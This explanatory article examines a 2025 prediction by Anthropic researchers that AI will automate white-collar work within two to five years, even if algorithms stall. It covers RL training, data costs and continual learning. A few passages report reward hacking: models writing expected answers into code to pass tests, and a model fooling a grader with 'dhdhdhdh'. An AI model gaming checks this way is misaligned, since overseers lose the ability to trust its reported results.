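# Will AI replace white-collar workers within two to five years, and would it still do so if algorithms stopped improving?

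## What was predicted and what it would take to be true

White-collar work is desk work, now done mostly on computers, such as bookkeeping, programming, legal drafting, marketing and administration. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell AI systems that can do parts of it. These systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code. The newer ones also work as agents, operating software and carrying out tasks with many steps without a person guiding each one. Researchers and economists disagree about whether, and how soon, agents will take over whole office jobs.

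On 22 May 2025, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast released an interview with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The episode was titled *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can). Douglas said many strange futures were possible, but one thing seemed almost guaranteed: "a drop-in white collar worker at some point in the next five years". He thought it "very likely in two" (by May 2027) and "almost overdetermined in five" (by May 2030), but gave no percentages.

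Bricken also said that "even if AI progress totally stalls", office tasks are so valuable, and data on them so easy to collect, that we should expect them to be automated within five years, even if someone has to spoon-feed every task to the model. Douglas agreed but made a narrower claim, that if *algorithmic* progress stalled, which he did not expect, existing algorithms would still be enough to automate white-collar work, "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data".

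The two-year date applies only to the forecast that assumes continued progress. The claim that AI would still automate white-collar work if algorithms stopped improving uses only the five-year date. That claim is also about automating office work job by job, which is a lower bar than building a single system that could start work in any office.

### How the prediction changed in the retelling

Two weeks later Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic researchers predict a 'pretty terrible decade' for humans*, reported the exchange for the business magazine Fortune but misquoted Douglas's "a drop-in white-collar worker", a type of AI system, as "a drop in white-collar workers", which means a fall in the number of people with jobs. Nolan quoted the condition about data, but also applied the stall to the whole two-to-five-year window. The Indian broadcaster NDTV repeated the misreading in *AI Startup Experts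 Warn Of 'Terrible Decade' Ahead* and described the drop as big.

Retellings also exaggerated the hypothetical stall in progress. In *AI Experts Say White Collar Jobs Will Be Automated in 5 Years*, the Marketing AI Institute described progress stopping completely and said the models "are already that good", though it also mentioned job-specific data. The data was no longer mentioned by March 2026, when *Anthropic Study Reveals Current AI Models Could Automate Most White-Collar Jobs*, an AI-generated web page under the byline Gala Smith, presented the remark as research findings about existing models, true "even if all AI progress halted today". The page's only stated source is a post on X. Douglas and Bricken had given a few minutes of opinion in a conversation of more than two hours. Both had inside knowledge of the technology and worked for a company that sells it.

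Bricken can hardly have meant that the models themselves would stay the same, because a lab that collects data on every office job and gives it to a model to learn from is still training models. His words "totally stalls" are partly to blame for that misreading.

### Where the "drop-in" worker comes from

The phrase "drop-in remote worker" was about a year old by then. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Douglas told Patel that one section of the series grew out of a conversation he had with Aschenbrenner.

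Aschenbrenner pictured an agent that is onboarded like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the firm's software and can work alone for the equivalent of weeks to finish a big project. The models of 2024 were clever but fell short of this because they had no information about the firm, lost track of what they were doing on long tasks, and could barely operate a computer.

A drop-in white-collar worker is an AI system that takes on a computer-based job and does it as a competent new hire would, without the firm rebuilding the job around it. A very good assistant does not meet this standard. Weaker models need what Aschenbrenner calls "schlep", the tedious work of changing workflows and building infrastructure around them. A drop-in worker would need far less, so Aschenbrenner thought that firms might still be struggling to integrate the weaker models when it arrived, and that the economic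 effect could come as a jump.

### How models get better

Developers improve models with three inputs: training compute, algorithms and data. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single additions or multiplications). Algorithms are the training methods and the design of the model. Data is the material the model learns from. Aschenbrenner cites estimates of training compute of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023, an increase of several thousand times.

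Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text and is corrected every time. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task and is adjusted according to a score, such as whether its code passes the tests or its answer to a sum is right. This provides much less frequent feedback, and the model has to succeed at least occasionally to learn anything. To train a model this way on insurance claims, for example, a developer needs an RL environment, which is a simulated version of the task with its tools and a way of scoring the result.

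Running the finished model to do work is called inference, and it also uses compute for every hour that each copy runs. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, a place to keep notes, and a loop in which to act, check and try again. In the systems that Douglas and Bricken were describing, the model could write notes for later, but its training was over, so it did not change as it worked. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience on the job, of the kind an employee shows after six months.

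METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress on long tasks by the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR takes tasks for which it knows how long a skilled person needs, runs agents on them, and finds the task length at which the agents succeed half the time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent itself may need only ten minutes. At a stricter success rate, such as 80%, the horizon is shorter. Between 2019 and 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. The tasks come from software engineering and research, so the horizon is an indirect measure for office work in general. By January 2026, METR (2026) also had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do.

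### What counts as an algorithm

Whether office automation could survive a stall in algorithms depends on what one puts under that word, and authors differ.

The difference comes from how they measure progress. Anson Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, explains that researchers usually pick a level of ability and measure how much less training compute developers need to reach it each year. If this year's model matches last year's with a tenth of the compute, the software has become ten times as efficient. Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by that gain. But the gain includes everything that changed between the two models except the amount of compute, such as better training data. Ho concedes that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer for it.

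Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data should be counted separately from algorithmic progress, because there have been few important new algorithms in recent years while data has improved enormously. In an experiment that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in 2026, Patel and colleagues trained small models on different combinations of representative public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were tiny by commercial standards, and the researchers warn that careful data selection may matter less in large ones. The data improvement they tested was better filtering of web text, which is quite different from the records of office work that Douglas had in mind. Still, an author who assumes that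 "algorithms" stop improving rules out both gains under the broad definition, but only the smaller gain from newer designs under Millidge's.

Scaffolds raise the opposite problem. Developers add them after training, so a measure of training efficiency can miss them altogether. According to *Situational Awareness*, GPT-4 solved about 2% of SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, on its own and between 14% and 23% inside the scaffold of an agent called Devin. Aschenbrenner calls such gains "unhobbling" and counts them as a second kind of algorithmic progress. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), agrees that tools and RL are important algorithmic changes, but he leaves them out of the efficiency figures because they let models do new things, which no one can sensibly express as a saving in compute.

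Douglas's claim makes sense only if data is counted separately from algorithms. He supposes that algorithms stop improving while data keeps coming, which is close to a contradiction under the broad definition. Whether work on scaffolds counts as algorithmic improvement is a judgment call. Connecting a known type of scaffold to a firm's payroll software is ordinary engineering and could continue during a stall. A new kind of memory that gave models continual learning would be a new method, so a stall rules it out.

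### Three different stalls

People who say "even if progress stops" may have any of three situations in mind.

In the most severe version, all training stops, and firms can get more from existing models only through better instructions, better scaffolds and more patience. The AI-generated page describes this version, and so does part of Bricken's sentence when read alone. Eleven days after the episode, Patel (2025) discussed that sentence in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* and guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stalled totally.

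In a milder version only the methods freeze, while compute and data both grow. Labs train larger models, run RL for longer and build environments for more jobs, all with the techniques they already have. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a compact way to see what this leaves running. They write the time horizon as

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*),

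where *C* is training compute, *A* is the multiplier from better algorithms and *F* is whatever function turns effective compute into ability. The growth rate of *Y* then depends on the growth rates of *A* and *C* added together. Hold *A* still and the horizon goes on growing, more slowly, for as long as *C* does. But this is an artificial situation. In the same model, algorithms improve because researchers have compute for experiments, so a world with ever more chips and no new methods is one that somebody has to impose from outside. The formula also has no separate term for data, so it cannot express Douglas's condition without an extra one.

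Finally, methods and compute might both stay fixed while only data grows. Labs would keep training with the same amount of compute as before, but on better and more relevant data. Patel argues in the essay that, without continual learning, more data would also leave white-collar work in much the same position.

Douglas's sentence fits either of the two stalls in which data keeps growing. He doesn't mention compute in it, but elsewhere in the episode he expected labs to increase training compute dramatically over the next couple of years, so the version with growing compute is the natural reading. He did not claim that more compute would be enough with methods and data fixed. That much stronger claim is open to doubt because Aschenbrenner cites academic work in which the benefit of repeating the same text in training had all but vanished after 16 passes. RL blurs the line between compute and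 data a little, because labs use compute to generate a model's attempts at a task, which then become training material. Someone still has to supply the task and a trustworthy score. When Patel asked what data he meant, Douglas talked about pre-training on "every screen in America" and about rewards for work whose results are easy to judge, neither of which a bigger data centre provides by itself.

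### Capability, adoption and displacement

Douglas predicted when a certain kind of system would exist, which is a claim about capability. Adoption means that firms use the system for the work. Displacement means that fewer people are employed in an occupation because AI does the work, whether firms lay people off or leave posts unfilled. Each could come without the next, and each needs its own evidence.

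The fair test of capability is to put the system in a real vacancy, with the accounts, manuals and manager a new hire would get, and have the people who would judge the new hire judge its work after some weeks. If firms can buy a system by May 2027 that passes this test in a good range of office jobs, Douglas was right about the early date. Success in programming alone would not be enough, because code is unusually easy to check automatically, which Douglas himself gave as a reason models learned it first. A miss in 2027 would count against his forecast without refuting it, because "very likely" allows for a miss, but if no such system exists in May 2030, the forecast is wrong.

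The claim that the algorithms of 2025 are enough is harder to test, because algorithms have kept improving. If a drop-in AI worker arrived in 2028 thanks to a new method of continual learning, the dated forecast would come true, but this claim would gain no support. The closest test would be to train a model with 2025 methods on a large body of data from one occupation and see whether it can do the job well enough to keep it. Success by 2027 would be good evidence for the claim in that occupation. Repeated failures by 2030, despite plenty of suitable data, would be good evidence against the claim.

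Adoption can be measured by how firms use the systems they have. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had compared the tasks AI could in theory cover with the work people actually gave to Claude. In most sectors, actual use was a fraction of the potential, which the researchers attributed partly to legal constraints and technical hurdles. Widespread adoption by 2027 would mean that firms outside the technology industry hand over entire jobs and keep people mainly to supervise. If capable systems have been on sale for a year or two by 2030 and firms still use them only to help with parts of the work, then Aschenbrenner was wrong about how easily they would fit into existing jobs. But if a firm has to redesign a job before an AI system can do it, the system is by definition not a drop-in worker, even though the delay looks like slow adoption.

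Displacement would show up as falling employment in occupations where AI does most of the work, compared with similar occupations where it does little, while the amount of work done does not fall. A clear gap of this kind by 2027 would confirm early displacement. Steady or rising employment in 2030, in occupations where AI by then does much of the work, would refute the idea that automation must reduce employment. The national unemployment rate is a less precise measure, since people who lose one kind of job may find another. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no material rise in US unemployment from AI, at odds with the repeated warnings of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

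That finding bears much more on Fortune's version of the prediction than on what Douglas said. He did talk about a bad decade in which people have lost their jobs and the benefits have yet to arrive, but he gave no year for the losses, and he advised governments to plan for the case where white-collar work is "automateable". If office employment looks normal in May 2027, a predicted "drop in white-collar workers" will have missed its early date, but the drop-in worker could already be on sale.

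## The case that today's algorithms are enough

The argument Douglas and Bricken made in their conversation with Patel can be summarized as four premises. First, reinforcement learning on top of pre-training already produces expert skill wherever someone can score success. Second, office work breaks down into tasks that can be scored. Third, AI companies can buy or record data on those tasks. Fourth, employers spend so much on office wages that teaching a model each task separately would still be profitable.

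In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) finds that people who expect AI to cause mass unemployment rely on three beliefs: that AI will soon be able to do most white-collar tasks, that employers will adopt it quickly, and that too few new jobs will appear. Douglas and Bricken's argument supports only the first belief. They assume less than most people who hold it, though, because they don't count on better algorithms.

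### Expert skill from a score

Douglas said in May 2025 that researchers finally had an algorithm that could reach expert performance, given the right feedback, though he said this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. Answers in both fields can be scored unambiguously. Earlier training had relied on people picking the better of two answers, which they do poorly because, for instance, they tend to be swayed by length.

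Pre-training matters here because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn board games from scratch because every game has a result. An agent that started from scratch with accounting software might click for years without completing an invoice. A language model has been pre-trained on text about invoices, so some of its early attempts succeed and further training can build on them. Douglas thinks this is why language models can learn general office work when AlphaZero could not.

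Patel cited Tsinghua University research in which a model without RL, given enough tries at a question, did as well as one with RL. Perhaps RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give. Douglas replied that the researchers had probably used little RL compute, and that DeepMind's systems had learned to beat people at Go and chess from the score alone. That is a fair reply for Go, where the score is never wrong, but scores for office work can be wrong. Douglas acknowledged that models sometimes pass software tests by writing the expected answers into the code. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the RL environment business and at AI labs for Epoch AI, and repeatedly heard that preventing this kind of cheating, or "reward hacking", was the top priority.

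### Scoring office work

Douglas sees no fundamental difference between programming and other work on a computer. He says models can already read a screen, and the only added difficulty is that good feedback is somewhat harder to arrange. He attributes the slower progress outside programming to the labs' priorities, since code is immensely valuable and lab researchers respect an AI that beats them at competition mathematics much more than one that builds a better Excel model.

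Some office tasks are easy to score. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model makes a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and a program compares it with a correct one. Where there is no single right answer, a lab can use a marking scheme. Douglas cited an OpenAI study in which doctors wrote criteria for answers to medical questions and a model did the marking well enough. His rule of thumb was that if a person off the street could apply the criteria, a model probably can too. He was less confident about work that takes expertise or taste to judge. That is an important gap, because senior office staff spend much of their time making such judgments.

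Part of his answer was that long tasks can be easier to score than short ones. It's easier to tell whether a business makes money than whether one paragraph of its business plan is good. Likewise, a lab can check whether a finished website works, stays up and pleases its users without grading each design decision.

The model gets only one score after thousands of steps, and it may never succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Pre-training on recordings of ordinary screen work would expose the model to how people get through a month-end close or a contract renewal. It might then occasionally finish a task that is hopeless for a model trained only on internet text, and labs could set longer tasks with simpler scores. The recordings don't need to be scored, which makes them much cheaper per hour of work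 than hand-built tasks.

This argument is weakened by the fact that simple scores are often slow and crude. A business can make money by luck or by misleading its customers, and Douglas himself said that a goal like making money online left "incredible scope for misalignment", meaning the model might pursue it in ways nobody wanted. A bad audit may go unnoticed for years. Douglas accepted that slow feedback would hold back some fields, such as biology, where cells take time to grow, but he expected labs to get round this in many others by running lots of attempts in parallel.

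It is also unclear whether desk work is especially easy to score. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs* (2026) describes a study that rates how feasible reinforcement learning is in different jobs. It suggests that the next wave of AI may transform a very different part of the workforce from the writers, analysts and programmers whom earlier research singled out.

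### Where the data would come from

Douglas had in mind a mixture of data, from screen recordings to purpose-built RL tasks. A market for such tasks already exists, and Barber and Denain report fast growth in tasks based on routine company work, such as filing expenses or updating customer records. Douglas believes data explains most of the difference between what AI does well and what it does badly. He said even robots lag behind programming models mainly because the internet is full of code but has no equivalent record of how people move.

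Deployment could be another source. Patel observed that if copies of one model learned on the job, the model would accumulate the skills of every job at once. Douglas added that this would hold even if the models were a thousand times less efficient at learning than people. For example, a million copies learning at a thousandth of the human rate would together learn as much in a year as a thousand employees, and every copy could then have what they had all learned.

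That sum slightly overstates the case, since a million copies processing similar invoices don't see a thousand careers' worth of different problems. A lab would also have to train the model on the experience. It could do that without continual learning, by collecting records of the work and retraining the model at intervals with existing methods. But records of use can be misleading. Douglas said that a user's thumbs-up can be a terrible reward signal. When Claude gets some code 90% right, he sometimes closes it and copies out the part he wants, which would look like a failure in the records.

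### What it would cost to teach a model accounting

Douglas called the cost of all this trivial compared with the salaries involved. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), of the RL environment company Mechanize, put total pay at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. But those totals include nurses and bricklayers, so a single office occupation is a better test of his claim.

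According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), US employers had 1,449,500 accountants and auditors in May 2025, at an average wage of $94,750. Their wages total about $137 billion a year, not counting benefits or the self-employed.

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of an RL task at $200 to $2,000. A good copy of a complicated program such as Slack, for the model to practise in, might cost $300,000. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) forecasts that spending on compute will reach about $2,400 per task. The forecast assumes that a lab uses each task five times, and that each time the model makes 64 attempts and writes 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, each use costs $480.

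Suppose a lab buys 100,000 accounting tasks at $2,000 each and 100 copies of programs at $300,000 each. The number of tasks is a guess, as is the number of programs. The lab would spend

100,000 × ($2,000 + $2,400) + 100 × $300,000 = $470 million.

To recover the training cost in one year, AI must take over a share of accountants' work equal to that cost divided by their wage bill, divided again by the fraction of each saved dollar that is left to pay for the training.

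| Assumptions | Share of the work needed to break even in a year |
|---|---|
| 100,000 tasks; running the AI is free | 0.34% |
| 100,000 tasks; running the AI costs half the wages it saves | 0.68% |
| 100,000 tasks; the lab charges half the wages saved and spends half of that on running the AI | 1.4% |
| 1 million tasks; same fee and running costs | 13% |

If tax rules and software changed so fast that the lab had to buy everything again each year, it would need the same share every year, and that share is still small with 100,000 tasks.

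The running costs in the table are probably overestimates for any work that AI can do. METR's *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) concludes that, for most tasks, agents either cost less than people or cannot do the work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in METR's data that when models complete a task, their cost relative to human pay is no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones.

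Smaller occupations are less attractive to automate. For the 324,230 claims adjusters, examiners and investigators in the Bureau's figures, who earn $80,470 on average, the 1.4% in the table becomes about 7%. The country's 310 farm labor contractors together earn about $18 million a year, so no one would spend $470 million to automate their work. The claim that it pays to teach every task separately therefore holds for large occupations but not for very small ones, unless training for one job also helps with another.

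The calculation also overstates the savings by treating 1% of the work as 1% of the wages. If AI saves every accountant 1% of a 40-hour week, each gains 24 minutes and the firm's payroll stays the same. Employers save money only when the time saved adds up to whole jobs, or when they can take on more clients without hiring. Even so, the margin is so wide for a big occupation that cost is unlikely to prevent automation. The main uncertainty is whether $470 million of training would produce an AI that can do the work.

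### How far the training has to carry

That uncertainty is partly about engineering, because someone has to build good scores and realistic practice software. Buying data involves both engineering and money, and the wage bill is purely about money. But the conclusion depends most on how far skills transfer from the training tasks to tasks the model has never seen. Douglas and Bricken discussed this elsewhere in the interview but left it out of their short statement of the argument.

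Spoon-feeding a model every task, as Bricken describes, would remove much of the need for transfer between jobs, since a lab could teach accounting and claims handling separately. The model would still need transfer within each job. An accountant's next client will have a badly organised ledger, an old version of the software and an unusual arrangement with a supplier, and no set of 100,000 tasks will contain that combination. If a model can cope only with close copies of what it practised, firms will have bought many separate tools and will still need an accountant for the work those tools don't cover.

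Patel pressed this point by asking whether an AI could do his tax return, including going through his email for receipts and working out which were business expenses. Douglas kept answering that it could if someone at a lab cared enough to train it, and guessed that one person-month of effort would be enough. Patel was surprised that a model might still need specific training for this by the end of 2026. Douglas expected models to fill out company expense reports reliably by then, though.

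Douglas was optimistic because of how language models had developed. When GPT-2 was current, developers got the best results by training a small model further on one narrow task. GPT-4, trained on much broader material with much more compute, then beat those specialised models at their own tasks. He expected the same to happen with RL as labs used more compute for it. Bricken added that large models learn from fewer examples than small ones, and that the largest were probably still smaller than a human brain, with about 2 trillion adjustable numbers against the brain's 30 to 300 trillion connections between neurons. He admitted that he did not know how to convert one into the other. If larger models do transfer what they learn better, labs could get that improvement by building bigger models with today's algorithms.

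As evidence, Douglas pointed to a version of Claude that could investigate another model's hidden flaws, although Anthropic had never trained it with RL for that job. This is encouraging, but the job draws heavily on programming and science, which Claude had practiced a lot. Bricken said that one general skill RL teaches, abandoning a failed approach and trying another, was not yet transferring "incredibly well".

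Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to office work in *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*. They built a simulated customer-support organisation with 23 software tools and more than 2,500 records and other items, and report that agents trained in it gained skills that carried over to tasks outside it. This supports Douglas, but the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells RL environments, and skills carry over more easily to other tests than to a real company.

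Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, share Douglas's hope but think it will require training on far more varied tasks. In June 2025 they judged that skills learned through RL transferred poorly and quickly broke down in situations unlike those in training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, that is roughly six years of non-stop human work. They expected good transfer to require thousands of different environments and something like 10,000 years of human work.

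Spoon-feeding models one job at a time might, in principle, also give them enough variety for broad transfer. If each of the 100,000 accounting tasks took a person eight hours, the set would amount to about 90 years of non-stop work. By a very rough estimate, similar sets for 110 occupations would reach 10,000 years and cost some $52 billion. A lab would have to spend far more than Anthropic was reportedly considering. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

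### Later statements

Douglas said in the interview that he would push back his dates if there were no reasonably robust computer-using agents by about May 2026, unless the labs had put all their effort into programming. That exception makes his forecast harder to test, because he could always attribute slow progress on office work to the labs' focus on programming.

He has since become more optimistic about new methods. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. This doesn't contradict what he told Patel, since he never expected algorithms to stall, but his own forecast relies less on spoon-feeding than the argument about a stall would suggest. Others come closer to that argument. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that simply scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable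 from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that models stuck at about their current level, without continual learning, would still have a transformational impact.

Barnett and his co-authors are more doubtful, even though they sell the kind of training Douglas wants. In April 2025 they wrote that Mechanize would produce the data needed to automate work comprehensively. Two months later they proposed having models rebuild existing software from a specification, which would supply a huge number of training tasks, but they said they doubted this would lead to the full automation of labor. They thought it could produce AIs that finish very complex software projects but still can't manage or plan well outside software, and that the field would then need another new paradigm.

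## The case that AI must first learn on the job

A lab that teaches a model accounting task by task has to know in advance what the job involves. But much of what makes an experienced employee useful is specific to one employer, and often nobody has written it down. Patel thinks the prediction fails for this reason. In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that AI would do plenty of subtasks but could not work as an employee until it could learn on the job. He gave even odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

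His evidence came from his own business, where he had spent probably more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post online and help draft essays. He rated the models' work 5 out of 10, even though these are short, text-in, text-out tasks that they ought to be very good at. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript, but he still paid a person to do it because the person got better over time.

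### What a model keeps from a day's work

When Patel drafts an essay with a model, he gives it an outline and asks for one passage at a time. The first few are bad. After he rewrites one himself and shows the model what he wanted, the next passage is often good. By the following session the model has lost all of this, so he has to start again.

This happens because a model has two places to hold information. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same while customers use it. Its context window holds the text it is working with, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Patel's corrections go into the context window, which is empty at the start of the next session. A human editor who has been told ten times that an opening is too slow stops making slow openings, and can apply the lesson to interviews on subjects new to her.

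Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who later led AI at Tesla, made much the same complaint to Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). He compared a model's weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and its context window to working memory. By Patel's calculation, training the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 stored about 0.07 bits in the weights for each token it read, while each token in the window takes up 320 kilobytes, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy thinks that people move the useful part of the day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, and that language models have no equivalent.

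He had just run into this problem while writing nanochat, a small chatbot program. He had replaced the standard component for synchronizing eight processors with his own routine, and the coding models kept trying to put the standard one back, whereas he would presumably have had to tell a new colleague only once.

### How much more practice a model needs

A lab could try to train Patel's corrections into the weights, but training takes far more examples than a person needs. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the difference close to a millionfold, which is accurate near the top of that range, but even at 10 trillion tokens it would be 50,000-fold.

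Patel rejects the objection that the comparison is unfair because evolution did our pre-training for us. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so he argues that evolution can't have passed on a trained brain. It may have passed on a better way of learning, but that would support his argument. Evolution also doesn't explain why pre-trained models still need hundreds of experts to teach them each further skill, even polishing a Word document.

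Bricken's hope was that larger models would close the gap, since they learn from fewer examples. Patel tests this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

*L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. If a lab could make *N* infinite, the middle term would vanish, and the lab could cut *D* until the last term had grown by the same amount. For a model that started with the best balance of size and data, this would reduce the data needed by a factor of (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*). With the published values of 0.34 for *a* and 0.28 for *b*, that is about 8.5, and Patel puts it at roughly ten. An infinitely large model would therefore still need thousands of times more text than a person.

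The formula covers pre-training, though, and a bigger model might still pick up an employer's preferences faster within a session. Douglas admitted to Patel that there was no evidence that models learn as efficiently as people. Bricken said we forget that people have to be shown a lot too, and that anyone opening Photoshop for the first time would want to watch a demonstration. That's fair, but one demonstration is far less teaching than hundreds of experts provide.

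Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel on this. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental.

### Why a stall would matter

If learning on the job needs a method nobody has found yet, no amount of extra compute would produce a drop-in worker if algorithms stopped improving, and Bricken's claim would be false. This argument holds only if office jobs need this kind of learning and existing methods can't provide it.

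A competent new hire knows nothing about the firm on the first day either, but the employer accepts this because the person will know a lot by the sixth month. An AI that never learned on the job could make up for it by starting out better, at least in jobs that are much the same everywhere. Patel accepts this for some work. He writes in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that because so many people do the common tasks of an accountant or analyst, a lab can spread the cost of very inefficient training over billions of sessions.

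Patel (2025) thinks most jobs involve too many tasks particular to one workplace for AI to be trained on each in advance. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel objects that the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that it would not be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for that and then another for her next small task. He says people do a hundred things a day that need this sort of local judgment.

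Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, commenting on Patel's June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, disagreed that a lack of continual learning was what held models back on most useful tasks. He wrote that they could not yet match what a software engineer could do in three hours because they were bad agents or got confused. Nobody picks up much of a firm's unwritten knowledge in three hours, so this is a good objection to treating continual learning as the main obstacle in 2025. The objection weakens as agents get better at short tasks and the longer ones remain. Greenblatt also doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

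Karpathy told Patel that reinforcement learning is "terrible", though better than earlier methods. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer. Training makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

Labs have tried using a second model to grade each step of a model's work. In one case Karpathy described, the scores suddenly became perfect because the model being trained had learned to write "dhdhdhdh", which the grader marked as correct. A lab can add that example to the grader's training, but other outputs will still fool it. A model also gets worse if it trains on too many of its own thoughts about its experience, because they are nearly all alike, even though each one looks reasonable. For example, he said ChatGPT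 knows about three jokes. He guessed that the field needed "three or four or five more" major updates to its algorithms, and about a decade. He said the decade was an intuition based on some 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

Greenblatt saw less difference between how people and models learn. He argued that people also notice when something went well and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expected training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP soon, some 3,000 times as much, so labs can waste a great deal of compute. If he is right, known methods and more compute might get a model most of the way to learning on the job, and a stall in algorithms would be less damaging than Patel thinks.

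### Longer windows and written notes

Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become productive. One reply is that those six months could fit into a model's context window, so its weights would never have to change. Patel takes this reply seriously in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast.

His own figures indicate the scale. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, or 2 million words at 2,000 an hour. If each word is one token and takes up 320 kilobytes, the context window needs 640 gigabytes for every copy of the model, compared with about 140 for Llama 3's weights. That leaves out everything on the screen except words. Newer designs make much longer windows possible, so storage alone may not rule out keeping six months of work in the window.

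It is less certain that models would make good use of such a long record. Dario Amodei had told Patel that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it is used on long ones. Patel took this as a sign that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones, though he said he might be reading too much into the remark. A lab could keep training models on longer contexts during a stall, but inventing a way to handle long texts with less computation would count as algorithmic progress. Karpathy's example of such an invention was sparse attention, which concentrates on selected parts of the text and was used in a 2025 model from DeepSeek.

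The cheaper alternative is for the model to write notes. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, summarises a long session when the context window fills up. Patel found that it often then undid an improvement he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well outside programming, where less of the work is text. He compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes the usual arrangement as large collections of text files, from which software inserts the ones that seem relevant into the context. The software often chooses poorly. For example, Claude's memory might connect a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

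Experiments suggest that bad notes can be worse than none. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a test of how an agent performs after the facts it has stored change. An agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21, as did one that let the newest entry override older ones, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The researchers called the change in facts a full reversal. Most offices go through less change than that in a month, but suppliers do change their bank details and managers do change their minds. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on continuously running agents, which found that the field had concentrated more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it.

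All of these systems are scaffolds rather than new learning algorithms, so engineers could keep improving them even if algorithms stopped improving. The test also measured whether an agent keeps track of facts correctly, and facts are easier to write down than an editor's taste. Douglas told Patel it was an open question whether a capable model with good notes would be enough or whether the weights would have to change for each user.

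### Retraining on the job

Changing the weights for each user doesn't strictly need a new invention. Labs already fine-tune models, which means training a finished model a little more on a small set of specialised examples. Greenblatt thought fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's transcript and clip problems, but that no company had yet made it easy to use. Douglas likewise said models would become incredible at whatever Patel wanted if someone built a feedback loop for his podcast.

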